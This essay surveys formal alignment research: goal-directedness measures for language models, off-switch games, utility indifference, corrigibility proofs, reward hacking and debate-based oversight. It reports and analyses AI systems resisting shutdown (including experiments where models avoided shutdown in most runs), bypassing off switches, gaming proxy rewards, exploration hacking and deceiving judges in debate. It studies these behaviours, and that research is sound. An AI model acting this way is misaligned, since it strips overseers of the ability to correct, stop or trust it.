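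The other trap is judging a definition by the standards of pure mathematics, such as complexity, elegance and generality. Shimi thinks most good definitions in alignment need only basic tools such as graphs and probabilities, though he mentions Kosoy's work as a possible exception. He would give up elegance for accuracy. He also warns against too much generality. If every case a researcher will meet lies in ordinary Euclidean space, there is little point in finding the weakest assumptions under which a definition would work in more unusual spaces. He adds that philosophers and social scientists may need the opposite advice, because they are often too suspicious of formal models.

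### Whether a clear concept needs a formula

A commenter defended formalising early, arguing that people who are no longer confused about a concept should be able to formalise it with little further effort, so failing to do so suggests they are still confused. The commenter borrowed Yudkowsky's test of whether one can write the program. The program might be useless, but trying to write it would show whether the understanding was real. On this view, many formulas that look premature are a normal part of checking one's understanding.

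Shimi agreed that it should be possible to formalise a completely understood concept, but thought that an idea can be useful long before that. His examples included deception, the orthogonality thesis (that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal) and convergent subgoals (intermediate aims, such as gaining resources, that help with many different final goals). Alex Turner's mathematical work on power-seeking captures part of this last idea. Shimi did not think it covered every such subgoal, but people had still learned a good deal from the informal idea.

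Failing the commenter's test of writing a formula is some evidence of confusion, but passing it is only weak evidence of understanding. Shimi had written exact formulas for goal-directedness and still had to start again.

### Goal-directedness in language models

Researchers have since proposed definitions of goal-directedness that they can calculate. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition on prediction. Roughly, a mouse is directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its movements by assuming it is trying to get the cheese. The score is lowest if the mouse moves at random, and highest if there is always one best move and the mouse makes it.

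Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that such definitions, including one by Shimi and two co-authors, confuse goal-directedness with ability. A system might fail because it cannot do the task or because it does not make full use of what it can do. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its available resources and capabilities for a given goal:

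GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, but every measurement contains some error. In a separate test, the researchers ask the model only to estimate a block's height, and they record its error. They then simulate the towers it would build if it always measured as carefully as in that test. Two randomly chosen blocks have an average combined height of 15 cm. If, for example, the simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's real towers average 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

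Adding a constant to every result, or changing centimetres to inches, leaves this score the same, so it avoids the fault Wentworth found in Shimi's formula. But it assumes that a model does its best on the small test. A model that was careless there too would look less able, and therefore more goal-directed. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to finish quickly, it could be pursuing that goal very well while measuring too little.

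Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still fell short of its estimated ability. The models' ranking was similar across the tasks, which suggests the score reflects something stable about each model, at least when stacking blocks. All eight models are now well out of date, so the definition is likely to stay useful longer than the results.

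Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such score can be objective. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero for everything the mouse could do. In Everitt and colleagues' formula, all the results are equal, so the score is 0/0, which is undefined. That seems reasonable, because the maze provides no evidence either way. Rajcic and Søgaard think technical problems of this kind are easy to fix.

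A harder objection is that a goal can always be described in more detail. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. Other agents make the problem worse. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, a second mouse has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

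An experimenter can settle some of these questions, for example by swapping one cheese for another, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. A score therefore depends on which goals the researchers compared. This is expected if a definition is meant to serve a purpose, and it is a good reason to publish the list of rival goals with the score. Rajcic and Søgaard ask researchers to state their assumptions and would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, though they do not reject measurement.

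They also doubt that researchers can find goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, because networks can do the same task with very different weights, and researchers usually look at a network's activity while it runs.

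Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did look at internal activity in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the real grid and on the reconstructed one. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were best moves on the reconstructed one. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal with an inaccurate picture of the grid.

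That figure needs some caution because there are only four directions to move in, so even a wrong map will make some mistakes look sensible by luck. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. The reconstruction did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes a match easier.

Another of their experiments shows why the list of rival goals matters. The model always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. Measuring only how often the model reached the goal would have given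 a success rate of 98.9% and missed this behaviour.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the map that the probe found. When Arghal and colleagues changed the activity in a single layer at the positions where they had read the map, the model's choices did not change. They could alter its choices only by changing every layer at once at certain other positions. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those that store them. By that standard, the probe shows that the model contains information about the goal, but not yet that this information guides its moves.

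## Testing an argument in a small formal model

Once researchers have defined their terms, they can test many claims quickly by building a model small enough to work through every case by hand. For the off-switch game, for example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved their theorem for every belief the robot could hold, but a robot that considers only two outcomes is enough to show why the theorem is true and where it stops applying.

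### The off-switch game with numbers

Suppose a robot's planned action is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who never makes a mistake, the human permits the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot whose goal is to benefit the human therefore waits. This is a counterexample to the claim that every goal gives a machine a reason to disable its off switch.

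Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

| Human's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Act |

The robot stops waiting when *e* exceeds 0.4, which is also the probability that acting would do harm. The threshold equals the probability of harm for any belief that favours acting. If the action is good with probability *p*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so waiting is better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*. The robot therefore defers only to a human who is less likely to be wrong than it is. For example, if it is 99% sure that the action is good, it will not wait for a human who errs more than 1% of the time.

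An AI that is unsure what people want may still not accept shutdown if the human makes mistakes, and it becomes less unsure as it learns. This is a problem for the plausible argument that an AI will accept shutdown as long as it has some doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a car that was wrongly confident in its own driving would also refuse to let an adult switch it off.

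Their model of human error is more realistic than a fixed rate, because people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The human permits an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the human errs 27% of the time when the stakes are ±10 and 47.5% of the time when they are ±1. A robot that is 60% sure its action is good would therefore wait for the human when the stakes are ±10 and act alone when they are ±1.

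Designers could make the robot less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, but it would then sometimes wait when acting is better. Suppose the human errs 45% of the time and the robot believes that its action is equally likely to be good or bad. The robot will wait, even though waiting is actually worth 1.5 and acting is worth 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

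The effects of other changes to the game are just as easy to calculate. If asking the human reduces the payoff by more than 4, even a perfect human is not worth asking. The robot may also have another way to learn what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave out this possibility and call the omission an important limitation. Suppose the robot could disable its switch and then run a check that is right 95% of the time. That would be worth 5.5, while waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 5, so the robot would disable the switch.

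Later versions change how the human communicates or errs. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's wishes from preferences the human has expressed. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

### When the human and the AI know different things

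The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. Their main example is an AI that has obtained some code to delete files from a person's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code works properly on only one of them. All four combinations are equally likely. The human knows which version the computer runs, and the AI knows which version the code is for. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following to both of them:

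| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which code the AI has. On version 1.0, permission is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so the human agrees. Averaged over the four combinations, this plan is worth (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

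The human and the AI do better if the AI runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has code for 2.0. This gains the +3 that the human had been refusing for fear of a crash, and makes the plan worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, more than any other plan. The human is perfectly rational and the AI wants exactly what the human wants, yet the AI bypasses the off switch half the time. In half of those cases, it runs code that a fully informed human would have stopped.

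An obvious remedy is to tell the human more. If the AI can report which code it has, the human can make every decision correctly, the AI can always wait, and the result rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the human only some of the missing information can make the AI defer less. In a variant of the game there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code:

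| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When the human can see only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the AI to always wait. The human then agrees only on version 2.0, so the average payoff is 1. When the human can see the whole version number, always waiting yields an average of 7/6, but the AI can reach 8/6 by running code A without asking and waiting only with code B. The human now knows enough to handle code B well, so the AI does better by keeping those requests separate from requests about code A.

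Garber and colleagues also found games in which the AI defers less after it loses information, or after it gains a limited way to send messages. These effects can persist when the human ignores what the AI's choice to wait reveals, so they do not depend on coordination between the two. Giving such a human extra information can lower the shared result, so an AI that controls what the human sees might have a reason to withhold some of it. The games last one round and assume that asking the human has no downside, so they give little evidence of how often any of this would happen in practice.

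### Making an agent indifferent to its switch

The AI in all these games already aims at what is good for the human. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) doubted that uncertainty would help if the aim were wrong. They imagined programmers who tell an AI to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI would have reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging them.

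They therefore looked for a utility function, the score that an agent tries to maximise, that would make the agent accept shutdown whatever its ordinary task. The agent had to pursue that task as usual unless someone pressed the shutdown button, in which case it had to shut down. It also had to have no reason to prevent or cause the press, and any other agents it built had to obey shutdown commands too.

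A fixed reward for shutting down does not work. Suppose the task is worth 10 and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. If shutdown is worth 4, the agent expects 7 and would give up almost 3 to make sure nobody presses the button. If shutdown is worth 16, the agent expects 13 and would give up almost 3 to make sure somebody presses it, perhaps by behaving badly enough to force the programmers to do so. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but it stops working when the value of the task changes.

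Stuart Armstrong had proposed a way to keep the two cases equal, called utility indifference. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives its task score if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it receives

shutdown score + E[task score | not pressed] − E[shutdown score | pressed],

where E means the average that the agent expects after its first action. The last two terms make the average the same in both cases. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button and will not pay any cost to change the chance of a press.

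The formula also revealed two faults. Because the averages are equal, the agent chooses its first action only by E[task score | not pressed], as if nobody would ever press the button. Suppose it is about to write software for heavy machinery. Software that obeys the shutdown button takes a little longer to write, so the task score is 99 instead of 100. If the software doesn't obey the button, a shutdown would be a disaster scoring −1,000,000.

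| | Task score if not pressed | Shutdown score if pressed | Adjustment | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery obeys the button | 99 | 0 | +99 | 99 |
| Machinery ignores the button | 100 | −1,000,000 | +1,000,100 | 100 |

The agent chooses the machinery that nobody can stop, because the adjustment compensates it for the disaster.

The second fault is that the agent can raise its expected score by having the button pressed after bad luck. Suppose the task score is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, an unpressed button always means heads, so E[task score | not pressed] rises to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that cannot reach its own button might instead plan to do something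 destructive after bad luck, so that people will press it.

Making an AI indifferent to its off switch sounds sensible, and both faults are hard to see without the formula. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the problem with luck, but that the problem with the machinery would be harder. The formula also exposed a question hidden by the informal idea, which is how much of its task an agent should sacrifice to stay easy to shut down. The sacrifice needs a limit, because otherwise the agent might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking its switch.

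### Rewarding deference directly

Aran Nayebi takes a more direct approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* by rewarding the agent for waiting. The agent has separate scores for deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights decrease in that order, with gaps large enough that the agent never gives up a safety score to do its task better.

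For example, suppose that the task score runs from −5 to 5 and has a weight of 1. If an irreversible step lowers the score for irreversible effects by one point, weights of 23, 13, 12 and 11 for the safety scores satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting instead of acting raises the deference score from −1 to 1, which adds 46 to the total. The agent loses at most 24 on truthfulness, 11 on irreversible effects and 10 on the task, or 45 altogether, so it waits.

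Nayebi proves that such an agent always waits in a single round of the game with unequal information, whatever each side knows. In the file-deletion game, always waiting would reduce the average result from 1.75 to 1 if the AI could not communicate. But Nayebi's version lets the AI send messages, so it can truthfully report which code it has, and the pair can reach 2.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) points out that, unlike the original off-switch game, Nayebi's approach does not need the AI to be uncertain about human preferences. But Nayebi assumes much of what the original game had to derive. The agent waits because its utility function gives waiting the most weight, so the theorem mainly shows that the weights are consistent with each other. Neither this theorem nor the off-switch theorem shows how to build such an agent.

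Soares and colleagues had already warned against penalties for bad behaviour. If an agent has a reason to deceive its programmers, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways of deceiving them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared such a penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. Nayebi's weights can make truthfulness outweigh the task, but they don't help if the agent finds a way to score well on truthfulness while misleading people.

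Nayebi also proves a version for imperfectly learned scores, which caps the chance of failure at a constant times the total error. With the weights above, an error of at most 0.01 in the total score and a planning shortfall of 0.01 give a cap of about 12%. The abstract describes the learned scores as having a small mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the much stronger condition that the error is limited in every possible situation, not just on average. A score that is wrong by 100 in one situation in a million, and otherwise perfect, has a mean-squared error of only 0.01, and an agent that searches for high scores may seek out that situation.

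The result for several rounds has a more restrictive condition. Each safety margin must exceed 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* is the largest possible total score and the discount factor γ is how much the agent values a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now. One of these margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and *M* is more than four times that weight, so the condition as printed can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only agents that care very little about the future, while the concern about shutdown is mostly about agents that plan ahead.

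Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm. To show that people benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human presses the switch whenever the AI's action would do more harm than good on average. Over several rounds, the guarantee as printed also requires the worst safe situation to be as useful as the best possible one, with no errors.

Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. The proof uses an agent that runs another program and stops being corrigible only if that program finishes. A program that could check every agent could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The theorem does not rule out checking a particular agent, or checking any agent for a limited number of steps.

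### Proxy rewards

A reward function gives an AI a number for each thing it does. Developers often train on a proxy for the true reward because they cannot write down everything they want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another while the true reward ranks them the other way round. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

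Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen, it never ranks one set of rooms above another that is worth more to the owner. Leaving out a detail seems safe if it is small enough.

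This stops being true if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time.

| Policy | Proxy reward (attic and bedroom) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen, plus attic half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy now prefers the worse policy, so it is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the possible policies include every random mixture of actions, a proxy that is not constant can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if the true reward is constant. A policy's average reward is the sum of how often it does each thing, multiplied by the reward for that thing. When a policy can change slightly in every direction and two such sums rank policies differently, some small change raises one sum and lowers the other. The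 result also holds if developers consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic.

An earlier theorem stated that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem lacks a condition. Suppose there are only two policies and the true reward prefers one of them. A non-constant proxy either agrees, and so ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or disagrees, and so is hackable. The theorem needs a proxy that does neither, so it fails in this case. It is correct if the policies differ in more than one direction, and the paper calls the omission a minor oversight. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for an AI that plans with an imperfect model of its environment.

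### Whether the hope or the definition fails

Some researchers attribute the impossibility result to the definition of hackability. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls that definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes one that starts from proxies correlated with the true reward. Skalse and colleagues had already called their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only reversals involve policies that training would never find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy would give that policy a low score.

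The definition also doesn't measure how bad the result is. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, we can know that a proxy is hackable without knowing whether the trained policy will do good or harm. The proxy that leaves out the kitchen is hackable, but a robot that maximises it still cleans two of the three rooms. If cleaning the kitchen would instead destroy something worth 100, a proxy that rewards all three rooms equally would be hackable in the same sense, but a robot that maximises it would do 98 more harm than good.

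Some evidence also suggests that reversals often cause no trouble. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies for nine tasks and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. Given the theorem, we should expect nearly any imperfect proxy to be hackable, so hackability alone does not distinguish those five tasks from the other four.

The theorem refutes the hope that developers could leave details out of a reward and still have a guarantee that holds for every possible path of training. It leaves open whether a reasonable proxy will work if developers limit how hard they optimise it and check the result. To assess that, researchers need a definition that accounts for which policies training is likely to reach and how much harm a reversal does. A simple option is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate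 Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only the newly optimised policy and a trusted reference policy, and gives conditions under which the proxy is unhackable for that pair.

### What a small model can refute

The file-deletion game refutes the claim that a helpful AI will always defer to a rational human, even if real AI systems don't resemble the game. To defend the claim, people have to add a condition, such as that the human knows everything the AI knows, and others can then ask whether real systems meet it.

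Small models are much weaker evidence that something will happen than that it can. The file-deletion game shows that an AI can have a reason to avoid shutdown, but in that game avoiding shutdown helps the human. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that many arguments for AI catastrophe skip the step from avoiding shutdown to causing harm. Even if survival would help an AI achieve most goals, an existential catastrophe would ruin many of those goals. The claim that an AI would resist shutdown to cause a catastrophe therefore requires further assumptions about what it wants and how much. Theorems about power-seeking need similar scrutiny.

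Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The theorem shows that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens after any tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. The theorem would not apply to an agent that objected to the tampering itself. It is therefore useful to designers mainly as a list of assumptions they could try to make false.

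Experiments are needed to find out how often real systems resist shutdown. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained exactly how to comply. The off-switch games leave out resistance that comes from unclear instructions, because they assume the AI already knows what the switch does and how to let the human use it.

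## Proving that a training procedure works

The off-switch theorems do not show how to produce an agent with suitable goals. Because developers shape AI systems through training, some researchers try to prove that a training method rewards the behaviour they want, even if they can prove nothing about the finished network.

The main example is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed for questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave more true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that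 an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this line of argument, not compare every destination. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a particular setting, but they proved a theorem about an idealised version of the proposal.

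### How a weak judge can check a long calculation

For the theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can decide only problems it can solve itself. With one adviser, it can also decide problems whose solutions it can check. With two debaters who play perfectly and take polynomially many turns, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every such problem amounts to asking whether Alice can win a certain game whatever Bob does, and the debaters play that game once.

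Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the sum of a table with 1,048,576 entries. Every entry is 5, so the true total is 5,242,880, but Alice claims 5,242,883. She must give a total for each half of the table, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to her claim. If they do, at least one of the totals is wrong, because her claim is wrong. She might give 2,621,440 for the first half, which is correct, and 2,621,443 for the second. Bob points to the second half, and Alice splits it the same way. After 20 halvings only one entry remains, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. If Alice has put the whole error in one half each time, she now has to claim that this entry is 8, and the judge looks it up and finds a 5.

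The judge has done 20 additions and looked up one entry, instead of adding more than a million numbers. If Alice had told the truth, all her totals would have been right, and Bob would have lost wherever he pointed.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. In a calculation by 1,048,576 two-input logic gates, for example, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to identify that gate and three more for its output and two inputs. The theorem also assumes all-powerful debaters, and it counts bits, which are a poor measure of human effort when the judgement is difficult.

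All these results rest on assumptions that are easy to meet for a sum but not for an AI system.

| Assumption | In the disputed sum | With AI debaters and a human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters play perfectly | Bob only has to add | Bob may know that a claim is false without being able to find the error |
| The judge gets the last step right | The judge reads one number | People make mistakes, and may share a bias |
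| The judge's verdict is fixed | The entry never changes | The same person may decide differently on another day |
| Nobody can fake the evidence | The judge can look up the entry | Debaters may cite facts that the judge cannot check |
| Training finds the best strategy | There is no training | Researchers have to test this |

Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only", and did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

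### When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

Bob can find the wrong half of the table by adding up the entries himself. In 2020 Beth Barnes described cases where he has no such method, a problem now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice splits the possible divisors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Bob knows that she is wrong about one range, but not which. If she halves the range each time, reaching a single number takes about 1,000 halvings, and Bob has to guess the correct half every time.

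The 2018 theorem is still true, because a perfect debater would factor the number. Barnes came across the problem in experiments where people debated each other. The formal definitions then helped to state it exactly: the honest debater needed far more computation than the dishonest one.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives debate protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited time, and the judge consults a person only a fixed number of times. If the task is to draft a contract, for example, a person checks the same small number of sentences however long the contract is.

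Earlier theorems showed how a weak checker can verify the work of one powerful but untrusted prover. They require an exact mathematical definition of the task, and the main ones fail when steps depend on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that efficient checking is still possible if two provers compete in a debate. They also allowed human verdicts to vary at random, as long as the honest side's chance of winning exceeds one half by a fixed margin. If that chance is two in three, for example, the majority result of 101 independent debates is right more than 99.9% of the time. They formalised their main theorem for random verdicts in Lean.

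The protocol avoids obfuscation by requiring debaters to be able to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check carefully. Alice cannot do this for her 600-digit number, because her argument would have to rule out every possible divisor. The requirement also excludes many honest arguments. For a large piece of software, for example, Alice would need documentation so complete that it already answers every plausible criticism.

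### Letting the honest debater be uncertain

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) went back to splitting claims into parts but no longer required Bob to find the error. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and says which. She splits that subclaim next, and in the last round a person checks what remains. Each earlier round is scored by comparing Bob's probability for the claim with the one implied by his probabilities for its subclaims. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she predicted and loses if they differ in the other.

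Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, so Bob's estimate will be off by only 0.1. If she repeats this, the error will be about 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so hiding the flaw earns her almost nothing.

This creates a problem for an honest Alice, because Bob can also cast doubt on a good argument. If her conclusion needs eleven independent steps and Bob gives each a 90% chance of being correct, the conclusion has only a 31% chance. If she instead has eleven independent pieces of evidence and needs only a majority of them to hold, the conclusion has a 99.97% chance even with the same doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the second kind of argument stable. Their main theorem requires that changing the probability of every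 subclaim by less than some amount ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ε/2. With ε = 0.1, the majority argument meets this requirement, but the chain of eleven steps does not.

An honest Alice can win if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim herself. An honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's reward low even when her argument is unstable. Stability therefore affects debate's usefulness but not its safety, except when Alice makes an argument stable by collecting several pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol does not check. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because one false step can invalidate them, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking debaters for machine-checked Lean proofs of mathematical subclaims.

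The paper describes Bob's strategy as needing effort comparable to Alice's. This is true of how the effort grows as questions get longer, but the constant factors in the bound are enormous. Under the theorem's conditions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions correctly, so a 96% guarantee requires ε = 0.01. If an argument's length grows in direct proportion to the question's, each claim then has around 8/0.01 = 800 subclaims, taking the theorem's unspecified constants to be 1. The bound on Bob's effort contains the factor 2^(2 × 800), which has 482 digits. Bob might need much less effort in practice, but the theorem does not show that he would.

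The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists, not that ordinary training would find one. It builds the strategy by correcting Bob's probabilities whenever Alice can tell them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the truth.

### How much the new theorem settles

Commenting on *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes said that the mathematics impressed her but that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her question had always been how to recognise honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. A judge can easily avoid being fooled by ignoring every suspicious argument, but then also loses the good ones. She thought that the protocol did not solve her original examples and that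 "avoiding" in the paper's title was a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau replied that many people had not realised that the problem affects only usefulness, and that they should change their views significantly.

Both could be right. The theorem shows that obfuscation need not make debate unsafe, but debate's usefulness depends on how often people can find stable arguments. Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge cannot. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence for such a question.

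Another commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. Irving answered that the theorem assumes the two have similar knowledge and computing power, as two copies of one model would. If Alice were a stronger model, or a very different one, she could make arguments Bob could not defend against.

Charlie Steiner raised the problem of biased judges. If people always rate claims with a negative tone as unlikely, Alice can word her subclaims to exploit this. Bob must then either contradict the judge or give inconsistent probabilities, and he loses either way. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. He distinguished whether the result would be safe if people could check every branch of the argument, given the mistakes they would make, from whether training for debate produces that result. Steiner's objection concerns the first question, while theorems about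 debate mostly address the second.

### Combining a theorem with evidence

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where Irving works, has proposed using debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The safety case depends on four claims: the system has become good at debate, this skill makes it mostly honest, further training during use keeps it honest, and the company can tolerate occasional errors.

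Debate theorems support the second step. Their guarantee is asymptotic: it applies once training has come close to an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain much by changing strategy. Experiments and monitoring have to show that real training gets close enough. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest measuring Alice's average reward, which should stay above a known threshold if she is honest and has stable arguments, and fall below it otherwise.

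The fourth step is needed because the guarantee is only an average. If the system answers 1,000 research questions, a 96% guarantee still allows nearly 40 wrong answers, and these may be on the questions that matter most. Such a guarantee is acceptable only if a few errors cannot cause serious harm.

The first step has the largest gap. A model might engage in exploration hacking, avoiding certain strategies during training so that developers never reward them. It could then settle on a strategy that only looks like the best available. The safety case depends on preventing this, but according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, researchers know very little about how serious the problem is. The paper suggests building models that hack exploration so that researchers can test remedies on them. Researchers also don't know how far honest answers would translate into good actions,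 since a system can answer every question truthfully and still do harm that nobody asks about.

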